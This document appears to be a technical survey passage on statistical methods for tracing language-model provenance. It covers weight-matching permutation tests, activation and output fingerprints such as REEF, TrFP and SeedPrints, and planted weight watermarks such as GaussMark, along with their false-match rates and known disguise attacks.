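In the toy example, A's units pair with B's in order, so every $d_i$ is 0 and $r = 1$. Only one of the 120 pairings has a correlation this high, so the p-value is again 1/120. A's units 1 to 5 pair with C's units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences add up to 26, so $r = 1 - 156/120 = -0.3$. Of the 120 pairings, 89 have a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 0.74.

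Nobody can list all the pairings of a real layer, but for thousands of units a standard formula gives the p-value accurately. The tester calculates

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up the probability of a larger value in Student's t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. A correlation of only 0.1 across that many units gives a p-value of roughly $10^{-25}$, which the permutation test would need about $10^{25}$ copies to reach.

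Units in different layers can be reordered separately, so each layer provides an independent p-value. Fisher's method combines the p-values of $L$ layers by calculating

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom if the models are independent. Weak evidence adds up quickly. If each of 32 layers has an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined value is about 2 in 100 million.

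### Results on Llama models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 pairs were related and 141 were not. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B. The second column comes from the permutation test with 99 copies. The other two come from matching hidden units, the first by their weights in the up-projection (one of the matrices that feed these units) and the second by their activations (the values the units take when the model processes random tokens).

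| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Distance, 99 copies | Weights matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (unrelated) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber (unrelated) | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B (unrelated) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Llemma-7B | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |

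Both matching tests gave p-values this small for all 69 related pairs. The models in these pairs include Llemma, which Zhu and colleagues say had 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The 69 pairs come from only a few families, so they are not 69 separate successes, but none was close to the threshold.

A p-value below $10^{-307}$ effectively rules out chance. A false positive would more likely come from a mistake, such as loading the same file twice, or from an initialization scheme that gives certain positions special values in both models.

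The first column of results also shows that the distance between two models' weights can be a useful measure. Earlier researchers had rejected it because some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. Comparing each distance with those obtained using reordered copies of one of the two models removes this problem, since the copies' weights are exactly the same size as the original's.

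Comparing outputs does not test this null hypothesis. In the same experiments, Llama-2-7B's next-word predictions were closer to those of the unrelated LLaMA-7B than to those of its own fine-tune, CodeLlama. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the overlap between models' most likely next words. The overlap averaged 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data and 0.39 between fine-tunes and their base models.

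Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive had confirmed its origin. Comparing its weights with those of Llama-2-70B gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$. Two other models of the same shape, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave 0.57 and 0.54. The test shows only that two models share an origin, but Miqu appeared months after Meta published Llama 2, so Miqu must be the derivative.

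### A second test for disguised models

Shuffling the hidden units is enough to defeat these tests, and Zhu and colleagues also describe a more thorough disguise that rotates the embeddings, replaces the scale factors in the normalization layers, and adjusts the surrounding matrices to keep the outputs the same. After they disguised Llama-2-7B this way, the matching tests gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32 against the original. HuRef's three similarity measures fell to between 0.08 and 0.10, within the range for unrelated models. The disguise also includes changes other than the reorderings and sign flips that AWM can undo.

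The second test uses the structure of the feed-forward layers in Llama-type models. Each hidden unit calculates two numbers from the input, a gate value and an up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate value through a fixed function. Anyone who moves a unit's gate weights to a new position must move its up weights there too, or the model will multiply the wrong numbers. The test therefore runs ordinary text through both models and pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, once by gate values and once by up values. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two pairings.

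If an attacker shuffled model B in the toy example, A's units might pair with B's units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. The first test would compare this order with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and give a correlation of −0.1 and a p-value of 0.61. In the second test, gate values and up values would both produce the same pairing, so the correlation would be 1. On the disguised Llama-2-7B, the second test gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$.

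The test requires no assumptions about training, and the two models can have different numbers of layers and units. For models without gates, such as GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues first train a gated layer to imitate each model's layer, then compare the two gated layers. The result was $3 \times 10^{-61}$ for GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

They also tried to defeat the test by replacing each of Vicuna's feed-forward layers in turn with one twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the original. The values were $10^{-174}$ or lower for 31 of the layers and about $10^{-26}$ for the other, whose replacement imitated the original badly. The second test withstood this, but it therefore responds to something broader than copied weights. The replacement layers learned only from the original layers' outputs, and the first test would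 treat them as independent.

### How far to trust the second test's p-values

No theorem supports the second test. Reordering one model's units makes every pairing equally likely in the first test, but in the second it changes both pairings in the same way and leaves their correlation unchanged. Symmetry therefore does not determine how high the correlation should be for independent models. Two independent models might both develop a unit that responds to French text, for example. If the two units had similar gate values and similar up values, both pairings would match them, and the correlation would rise without any copying.

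Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the test on the 141 unrelated pairs. Its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. This supports using a threshold of 0.05 or 0.01, but 141 pairs are too few to check whether a value of one in a million occurs once in a million unrelated pairs. Testing the 32 layers separately gives 4,512 values, which is still too few.

They also trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the second test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. They see little difference between the checkpoints, and four values are too few to establish a trend. Still, one would expect a steady fall if shared data gradually made the two models' units more alike, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training data. The fully trained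 models among the 141 pairs are more reassuring, although few of them were trained on exactly the same data.

The gap between 0.03 and $10^{-307}$ is so wide that exact calibration rarely matters in practice, though it would matter for a value such as $10^{-5}$.

### Finding which layers someone reused

Because the second test works on one layer at a time, it can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared the 32 layers of the larger model with the 28 of the smaller one and counted a value below 0.0001 as a match. If the values behave like true p-values, the 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

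All 28 layers of the smaller model matched layers in the larger one, in the same order. The larger model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no counterpart, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer from the eleventh onwards. The pairing of units also showed that when Meta narrowed the first layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, it kept units from throughout the layer, not just the beginning.

The results were less complete for Llama 3.2-1B, where 13 of 16 layers matched. The matches before the gap fall on every third layer of the larger model, which suggests that the missing three came from its layers 24, 27 and 30, but their scores did not pass the threshold.

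Matching can also be applied to single tensors when only part of a model was copied. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that reused parts of Mistral-7B. In its first layer, the attention query matrix gave a p-value of $6 \times 10^{-190}$, while the gate and up matrices gave 0.52 and 0.72. A test of the whole model would have detected the link but not shown which parts were copied.

### SeedPrints

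*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the starting weights in a model's predictions. A language model with random weights already favours some tokens over others, even when its input is random, and the favoured tokens depend on the seed. Training changes these preferences almost completely. The rank correlation between the preferences before and after training was only about 0.006 on average, but this was still above the level expected by chance.

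SeedPrints detects this weak signal in four steps:

1. It feeds the same random inputs to both models. These are random vectors in place of token embeddings, so neither model can have memorized them.
2. For each model, it finds the outputs with the lowest average values and keeps those that are on both models' lists. The outputs can be token scores or the numbers in the last hidden layer.
3. For each remaining output, it ranks the inputs by how strongly they favour that output and calculates the rank correlation between the two models.
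4. It tests whether these correlations are higher than the correlations between two tables of random numbers.

Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens each. Comparing each trained model with its own starting weights gave p-values between $4 \times 10^{-10}$ and 0.007. Comparing trained models with the starting weights of other seeds gave p-values no lower than 0.035, even though all the models had seen the same data in the same order.

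Tong and colleagues also continued training one of the models on computer code. SeedPrints still linked the result to its parent, while four other methods scored it below the 0.8 required for a match. That failure is partly due to the threshold, since the plain cosine still ranked the true descendant (0.59) above a model from another seed (0.30).

On full-sized models, long training weakens the signal considerably. Vicuna's p-value against Llama-2-7B was about $10^{-96}$, but CodeLlama's was 0.002. Zhu and colleagues got a p-value below $10^{-307}$ for CodeLlama by matching its units. SeedPrints performed about as well as HuRef on LeafBench, and its main advantage is that it can recognize a model from a very early checkpoint.

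The weakest part of the method is its comparison with random numbers. Two unrelated real models might have slightly correlated outputs because they share an architecture, for example if both respond to unusually large inputs in the same way. When the signal is a correlation of 0.006, even a small effect like this could look significant. The results for different seeds suggest this is not a large problem, but they cover only a few small models. Zhu and colleagues' permutation test works with any measure of similarity, so reordered copies of one model could provide a sounder baseline for the version of the method that uses the hidden layer.

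The 2026 conference version by Tong and colleagues describes the biases as weak but detectable throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) presents SeedPrints as its own method and as an application of a broader study of biases at initialization, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. Zhang and Goldstein list SeedPrints among the few methods that produce p-values, but note that it requires running the models and cannot compare models with different tokenizers.

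Another exact test uses the random order of the training data instead of the random starting weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how a developer can check whether another model's behaviour is related to the order in which their own model saw its training texts. An independent model's behaviour should fit the true order no better than it fits a reshuffled order. The test does not need the other model's weights, but it needs at least part of the original training order and takes a lot of resources to run.

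### Testing one model against many

An investigator with an unlabelled model usually has many possible parents to test, and each test is another chance of a false match. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, comparing a model with 100 unrelated ones produces five false matches on average. Zhu and colleagues' second test gave a p-value of 0.049 for Llama-2-7B and the independently trained LLaMA-7B, and their two-seed experiment gave 0.03. Both would count as false matches at this threshold.

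The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to limit false matches when testing many candidates. It divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below 1% across $m$ candidates, the investigator declares a match only when the p-value is below $0.01/m$. The correction works even when the tests are related, such as when the candidates include both Llama 2 and its fine-tunes.

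For the 33,870 original models that Horwitz and colleagues found on the Hub, the corrected threshold would be about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The permutation test would need 3.4 million copies per comparison to reach it, but the p-values from matching units are well below it. SeedPrints' p-value of 0.002 for CodeLlama would no longer be significant at the 1% level with just five candidates. The number of tests excludes models that the investigator rules out beforehand because their tensors have the wrong shape, but it includes each similarity measure if the investigator tries several and reports the best. The correction limits false matches, but the share of reported matches that are true also depends on how rare true matches are.

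A single comparison may need the same correction if it involves a search. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, finds the rotation $U$ that best aligns two models' embeddings, then searches for the reordering $P$ closest to it. With $d$ numbers in each embedding, there are $d!$ possible reorderings, so they multiply the p-value by that number:

$$p = d! \, \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}(PU^{\top})^2\right)$$

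The trace, Tr, measures how well $P$ and $U$ agree and is at most $d$. For $d = 4{,}096$, the correction multiplies the p-value by about $10^{13{,}020}$, yet a trace of about 245, or 6% of the maximum, is enough to overcome it. Zhang and Goldstein report a perfect score on LeafBench. Their formula assumes that the rotation between unrelated models is completely random, a stronger assumption than the symmetry between units that Zhu and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that Adam, the usual training algorithm, is not symmetric under all rotations.

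*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests all the candidate ancestors of an unknown model together. Its null hypothesis is that every candidate is equally close to the unknown model. For each prompt, the method measures how much each candidate's answer differs from the unknown model's, then shuffles these scores among the candidates to see how small the lowest overall difference would be by chance. A low p-value shows that at least one candidate is closer than the others. That candidate need not be an ancestor. Unrelated models are rarely all equally close, and one trained on data similar to the unknown model's could also produce a low p-value.

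## Comparing models by their activations and outputs

Distillation leaves no copied weights to find, and some changes make copied weights hard to recognize. An investigator can instead run two models on the same inputs and compare what they compute. This takes more work than reading the files, because the machine has to load and run each model, so it is mainly worth doing in four situations:

- Someone has changed the architecture, as with the expanded model SOLAR-10.7B.
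- The file format resists direct comparison. Tang and colleagues could not calculate a plain cosine for models quantized with GPTQ, because the stored numbers no longer line up with the originals.
- The investigator suspects distillation.
- The model runs behind an online service that hides its files.

In the first three situations, the investigator can record the model's internal activations. An online service normally returns only the outputs.

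### REEF and centered kernel alignment

REEF, published in 2025, is the activation method that most later ones use as a benchmark. In its usual setup, it has three steps:

1. Give both models the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.
2. For each question, store the activations that leave layer 18 at the last token. For Llama-2-7B, this is 4,096 numbers per question, or about 3 megabytes in total.
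3. Compare the two sets of activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that AWM applies to weight matrices.

CKA compares how each model's activations relate across questions, because the activations of two models cannot be matched number by number. Their units have no common order, and one model may have more units than the other. As in AWM, CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of row products after subtracting the averages. Here each row holds one question's activations, so with 200 questions both tables are 200 by 200, regardless of the models' widths. The score is high when questions that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

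If each model had only one unit, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two models' lists of activations. Suppose three questions give activations of 1, 2 and 6 in one model and −3, −6 and −18 in another. The CKA is 1, although the lists have no number in common. A third model with activations of 5, 1 and 3 has a CKA of only 0.04 with the first.

REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. It works well even after long training. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Llemma-7B still scored 0.998 against Llama-2-7B, a link that HuRef did not detect.

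### Why unrelated models score high

The main objection to REEF is that unrelated models can also have similar activations. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.86 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B, and 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B. The models in each pair come from different developers, and neither is a known derivative of the other.

The bias in the basic CKA formula explains only some of this. Tang and colleagues used the corrected formula, and seven pretrained models with no known derivation between them still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore makes the models more alike, probably because they learn from similar data and solve similar tasks.

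They then ran REEF on the base and chat-tuned versions of the same seven models. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. Even with the corrected formula, raising the threshold would not completely separate related pairs from unrelated ones, because Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 against its chat-tuned version and 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7B.

Independently trained models score lower in some comparisons. Liu and colleagues measured a CKA of only 0.42 between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the independently trained OpenLLaMA. They also found that related models can score low. SOLAR scored 0.32 against Mistral-7B, whose weights it contains, and one method of pruning half of Vicuna's weights reduced its score against the original to 0.001.

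### Three alternatives to REEF

*FNF* borrows a technique from brain imaging. It runs both models on ten passages from Wikipedia and uses independent component analysis, a way of separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of units in each model that tend to become active together. It then tracks each group's average activity from token to token and calculates the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, averaged over the passages. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of unrelated models, but in Liu and colleagues' tests those scores stayed between 0.17 and 0.38.

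FNF linked SOLAR to Mistral-7B with a score of 0.57, but it also gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B a score of 0.54. Liu and colleagues count the Qwen result as a success because the models belong to the same family. Tang and colleagues treat different sizes of Qwen2.5 as unrelated because one size doesn't derive from another. By that standard the Qwen pair is a false match, yet it scored higher than one pruned copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which FNF gave 0.50. FNF seems better at recognizing a family than at showing that someone copied weights.

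*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how their attention shifts when changing one word alters a prompt's meaning. One pair of prompts differs only in whether parallel lines "never intersect" or "always intersect". For each attention head, AttnDiff subtracts one prompt's attention map from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one pair of prompts yields 3,072 numbers. AttnDiff uses 60 pairs and compares the models' results using CKA.

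In October 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed a method called TrFP, which measures how far each layer moves the activations. If $h_l$ is the list of activations after $l$ layers, TrFP calculates

$$\rho_l = \frac{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad \delta_l = \rho_l - \rho_{l-1}, \qquad e_l = \|h_{l+1} - h_0\|$$

The first number is the relative size of a layer's change, the second is how that size differs from the previous layer's, and the third is the total distance from the starting point. All three depend only on lengths, so reordering the units does not affect them. TrFP then subtracts each layer's average over 200 prompts. The remaining values show which prompts move the activations more than usual at each depth, and TrFP compares this pattern between models with cosine similarity. If one model has more layers, TrFP matches layers by relative depth.

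The table shows how the four methods score. The pruned models differ between rows, so the first column gives only a rough comparison.

| Method | Pruned models and their originals | EvoLLM-JP-7B and its three parents | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.73 on average |
| FNF | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| AttnDiff | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.75 on average, or below 0.22 |
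| TrFP | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.81 on average | 0.25 on average |

Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated families score below 0.22 on AttnDiff, but Tang and colleagues got an average of 0.75 for unrelated pairs using their own models and prompt pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, AttnDiff wrongly linked 71% of 672 unrelated pairs. That threshold was too low for a fair test, since related pairs averaged 0.99 and a much higher cutoff might have worked. Still, anyone who uses the method should first check how unrelated models score with the same prompts.

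TrFP made no errors on those 672 pairs or on 98 related ones. The test included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models. The researchers took the threshold of 0.5 from earlier work rather than tuning it to the results. But all the pairs came from seven families, and nobody has yet published an independent test.

TrFP's scores also do not show how much a model has changed, so a lower score is not a sign of a more distant relationship. Quantization normally changes a model far less than lengthy training like Llemma's, yet three models quantized with GPTQ averaged only 0.88 against their originals, while Llemma scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B.

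An attacker can defeat TrFP if they know the prompts. Tang and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning two models to lower the score on one set of 200 prompts. The score on those prompts fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, but it stayed above 0.5 on a different set that the attacker had not seen. The owner therefore has to keep the prompts secret, which makes it harder for others to check an accusation.

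### Testing a model through its outputs

If a service hides the model's files, an investigator can still send it prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare only the first token of each answer. They use short random prompts and avoid ones with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost every model would complete them the same way. The similarity of a suspect model $g$ and a possible parent $f$ is the share of $T$ prompts on which they choose the same token:

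$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big)$$

No fixed value of $\mu$ indicates a derivative, since unrelated models also agree on some prompts. The investigator therefore calculates the same share for several control models, which should resemble the possible parent in purpose and ability but have no connection to the suspect. For each control, with share $\mu_i$, a z-test checks whether the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often:

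$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the two shares. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. With 3,000 prompts, $z$ is 3.9 and the p-value is below 0.0001. With 500 prompts, the same gap gives a $z$ of 1.6 and a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The possible parent has to beat every control. The Holm-Bonferroni method, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction, sorts the p-values of the $m$ controls from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until the largest, which has to be below 0.05. If any p-value isn't below its threshold, the test reports no match.

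When there are several possible parents, the test first finds the model that agrees most often with the suspect. If that model is a control, the test reports no match. Otherwise, it checks whether that model agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every other model does, including the other possible parents.

Unlike the p-values of Zhu and colleagues, a low value here shows only that the suspect agrees with one model more than with the controls, not that the two share weights. Two medical models from different developers might agree unusually often because they learned from the same textbooks. If the controls were all general-purpose models, this agreement could look like evidence of ancestry.

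Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections from the Hub with over 600 models in total. One collection had 10 possible parents, and its models had one to four billion weights. The other had 57 possible parents and smaller models.

| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
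| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. Using more prompts identifies more true parents, but it also makes small similarities between unrelated models statistically significant, so precision falls. Recall was already close to its limit because the test can only select the most similar model, which was the true parent in only 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second.

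The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialized models for medicine and programming. Precision is close to 100% when an investigator names a single suspected parent in advance, because the test can then be wrong only if it picks that model.

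If the service charges for each query, choosing the prompts carefully can reduce the number of queries to the suspect model from 3,000 to about 500. For each prompt, the improved version tries 64 candidates on the known models and keeps the one on which they disagree most. With 57 known models, choosing 500 prompts takes about 1.8 million queries to those models, although the investigator can reuse the answers for other suspects.

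The test assumes that nobody has tried to evade it. A dishonest provider could change some of the model's answers, and Nikolić and colleagues did not study how well the test would work in that case. Even an honest provider may add hidden instructions to every prompt, which could change the first token even if the weights stay the same.

### A set of likely ancestors

A test that identifies only the closest model will miss the other parents of a merged model and the earlier ancestors of a repeatedly fine-tuned model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes MPS, which can return several ancestors. The method starts with the shuffling test described earlier. If the p-value is low enough, MPS moves the closest candidate into the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is significantly closer than the others.

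With enough prompts and an error rate of 5%, the set should include every true ancestor on the candidate list at least 95% of the time. This guarantee does not limit how many unrelated models the set contains. In principle, more prompts could make the set larger, because they also reveal small differences between unrelated models.

In experiments on 455 models from the Hub, each with up to three billion weights, the sets stayed small. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. By default, the method sends each model 100,000 prompts, compared with 3,000 in the previous method. Its performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors. Sending that many prompts is practical for a small model on one's own computer but could be expensive through a paid service.

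Testing all the candidates together also reduces false alarms. When the researchers instead ran REEF on each candidate separately, one false match was enough to flag a model unrelated to any of the candidates, and a false match became more likely as the list grew. With 50 candidates, they report a recall of about 0.1 for REEF, which they attribute to unrelated models being flagged. Such errors normally lower precision rather than recall, so the figure may actually be the share of unrelated models that REEF did not flag.

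Neither method can show with certainty whether two models are similar because they share ancestry or because they were trained on similar data. The training-order test described earlier (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) avoids this problem, because a link between a model and the order of the training data is evidence of a connection to one training run, not just to the data. But the developers of most open-weight models have not published their training order.

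### Qwen's influence on Nemotron models

Chang and colleagues checked whether two methods could detect the documented origins of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Cisco's method compares weights and has a catalogue of 184 models, while the method from the company VAIL compares behaviour and has a catalogue of 1,159. VAIL feeds fixed tokens to a model, uses the resulting token scores to approximate the model's behaviour with a matrix, and takes the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues as the model's fingerprint.

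For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in the catalogue (15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL) were Qwen models. The table gives the average for each group, with the range for individual models in brackets.

| Starting weights, according to NVIDIA | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
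| NVIDIA | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Dividing the first row by the last gives the enrichment. By Cisco's method, Nemotron models built from Qwen weights had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). By VAIL's, they had 1.89 times as many (1.53 to 2.24). The two values are not directly comparable because the catalogues and the numbers of neighbours differ. The order of the three groups was very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002.

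These results describe groups of models and cannot identify the parent of any one model. In Cisco's results, models that started from Qwen weights and models that started from NVIDIA's own both ranged from one to five Qwen neighbours out of 15. A new Nemotron model with five Qwen neighbours could therefore belong to either group. In VAIL's results, at least one model built from Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 neighbours, while one built from NVIDIA's weights had 38.

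VAIL's catalogue contains about 170 Qwen models, so a model that clearly belonged to the Qwen group could still have any of many parents. The fingerprints agreed overall with the release documents but could not have replaced those documents, which name the parents.

### Evidence of distillation

The two methods disagree in the row for NVIDIA's own weights. In Cisco's weight comparison, these models had no more Qwen neighbours than expected, but in VAIL's behavioural comparison they had 1.37 times the expected number. NVIDIA has said it uses Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without copying its weights. Chang and colleagues mention this explanation but cannot rule out that the disagreement comes from differences between the catalogues, the methods or the small samples of nine and ten models.

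AttnDiff offers a more direct test with FuseLLM-7B, which combines three models through their output probabilities instead of their weights. FuseLLM-7B's plain cosine similarity was 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B but almost zero with the other two, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B, so it evidently contains only Llama's weights. AttnDiff still gave it scores of 0.80 and 0.79 with the other two. Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated models score below 0.22, which would make these scores strong evidence that AttnDiff can detect what a model learned from another's outputs. But Tang and colleagues found that unrelated models average 0.75, in which case scores of 0.80 and 0.79 would not be unusual.

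TrFP's perfect result also included distilled models, but the test counted each one as related to its own family's base model. If the distilled models started from that family's weights, as DeepSeek's R1-Distill models did, TrFP may have detected the inherited weights rather than the teacher's influence.

Output tests should be better suited to finding a teacher, because distillation trains the student to give similar answers. An investigator with access to the weights could look for two models that agree unusually often but show no sign of copied weights. That pattern would fit distillation, but the results of Wu and colleagues suggest it would also fit two models trained separately on the same data. To show that one model was distilled from the other, the investigator would still need training records or another way to rule out shared data.

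## Watermarks and fingerprints planted before release

Two models can behave alike because they learned from similar data, so matching behaviour is rarely enough to establish where a model came from. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by planting, before release, a mark that no unrelated model would have.

A *weight watermark* is a pattern in the model's weights, so a tester needs the weight files to read it. A *planted response* is an odd answer to a secret prompt, so a tester can check for it through an online service. A *text watermark* is a statistical pattern in everything the model writes. It identifies a passage more directly than it identifies a model, because a second model trained on watermarked text can learn the same pattern without sharing any weights.

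### The simplest weight watermark

According to *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), Uchida and colleagues created the first weight watermark in 2017, in the middle layers of a neural network. The simplest version needs only a secret list of signs. Take $n$ weights $w_i$ with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma$. The developer draws a random key $k_i$, each entry $+1$ or $-1$, and moves every weight by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign:

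$$w_i' = w_i + \varepsilon k_i$$

To find the mark, a tester multiplies each weight by its sign, adds up the results and divides by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Since $k_i^2 = 1$, the score splits into two parts:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i w_i' = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i w_i + \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

The first part is noise that behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, because the signs are random. The second part comes from the mark and, with 100 million weights and $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.001$, equals $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ standard deviations. An unmarked model would score that high about once in $10^{23}$ tries. The mark changes the weights by only 0.1% of their size, compared with about 5% for light fine-tuning, so its effect on quality should be negligible.

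The derivation assumes that the weights stay in the same positions and that later changes are independent of the key. Reordering the units breaks the first assumption, and the tester must then restore the order. If both assumptions hold, fine-tuning, quantization and random pruning only add noise, and the score falls in proportion to the cosine similarity between the altered model and the marked one. The cosines below come from the earlier comparisons with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, except those in the last two rows, which are calculated.

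| Later change | Cosine with the marked model | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning as light as Vicuna's | 0.999 | 10 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.998 | 10 |
| Training as long as CodeLlama's | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Half the weights set to zero at random | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Equal merge with an unmarked copy | almost 1 | 5 |

Merging breaks the rule because it replaces half of the pattern without making the weights look any different.

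Rounding can also remove much of the mark if the developer adds it after the weights have been stored in BF16. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.02, so that $\varepsilon$ is 0.00002. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00002 to a stored weight and rounding again returns the old weight. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 70% of them would return to their old values and the expected score would drop below 4. The developer should instead add the pattern to a 32-bit copy before the first rounding. Some weights then round to a different BF16 number than they would have without the pattern, which preserves the shift on average.

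### GaussMark looks for the key in text

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) also adds a random pattern to the weights, but it draws each entry from a normal distribution and marks a single feed-forward matrix. The larger difference is that its test examines a passage of text.

Let $\theta$ be the original weights of that matrix, $\xi$ the key, and $s$ the spread of its entries. For a passage $y$ written in reply to a prompt $x$, the tester calculates the gradient

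$$g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This has one entry per weight and measures how quickly the passage would become more likely if that weight increased. For a small key, adding $\xi$ to the weights changes the log-probability of the passage by about $\xi \cdot g$. The marked model therefore tends to write passages for which $\xi \cdot g$ is large, and the score is

$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot g}{s\,\|g\|}$$

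If the passage is independent of the key, $\psi$ follows the standard normal distribution exactly. A cutoff of 1.64 therefore gives a false positive rate of 5% for both human writing and text from other models. The test requires the model's weights, but it takes less than a second for 1,000 tokens. *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models* (Bao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mark in the weights that a tester can extract from text without the model.

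A passage carries a much fainter trace of the key than the weights do, so GaussMark needs a stronger pattern. One test on Llama-2-7B used $s = 0.018$, which is 900 times the $\varepsilon$ in the rounding example. Block and colleagues compared three marked models with their originals on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 63.0% to 61.1%, Mistral-7B's rose from 42.9% to 43.2%, and Phi-3.5-Mini's rose from 84.2% to 85.5%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so none of the differences is clear evidence of an effect. When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers from the marked and original Llama, it preferred the marked model's answer 45% of the time, just below the 46% to 54% range for the original compared with itself.

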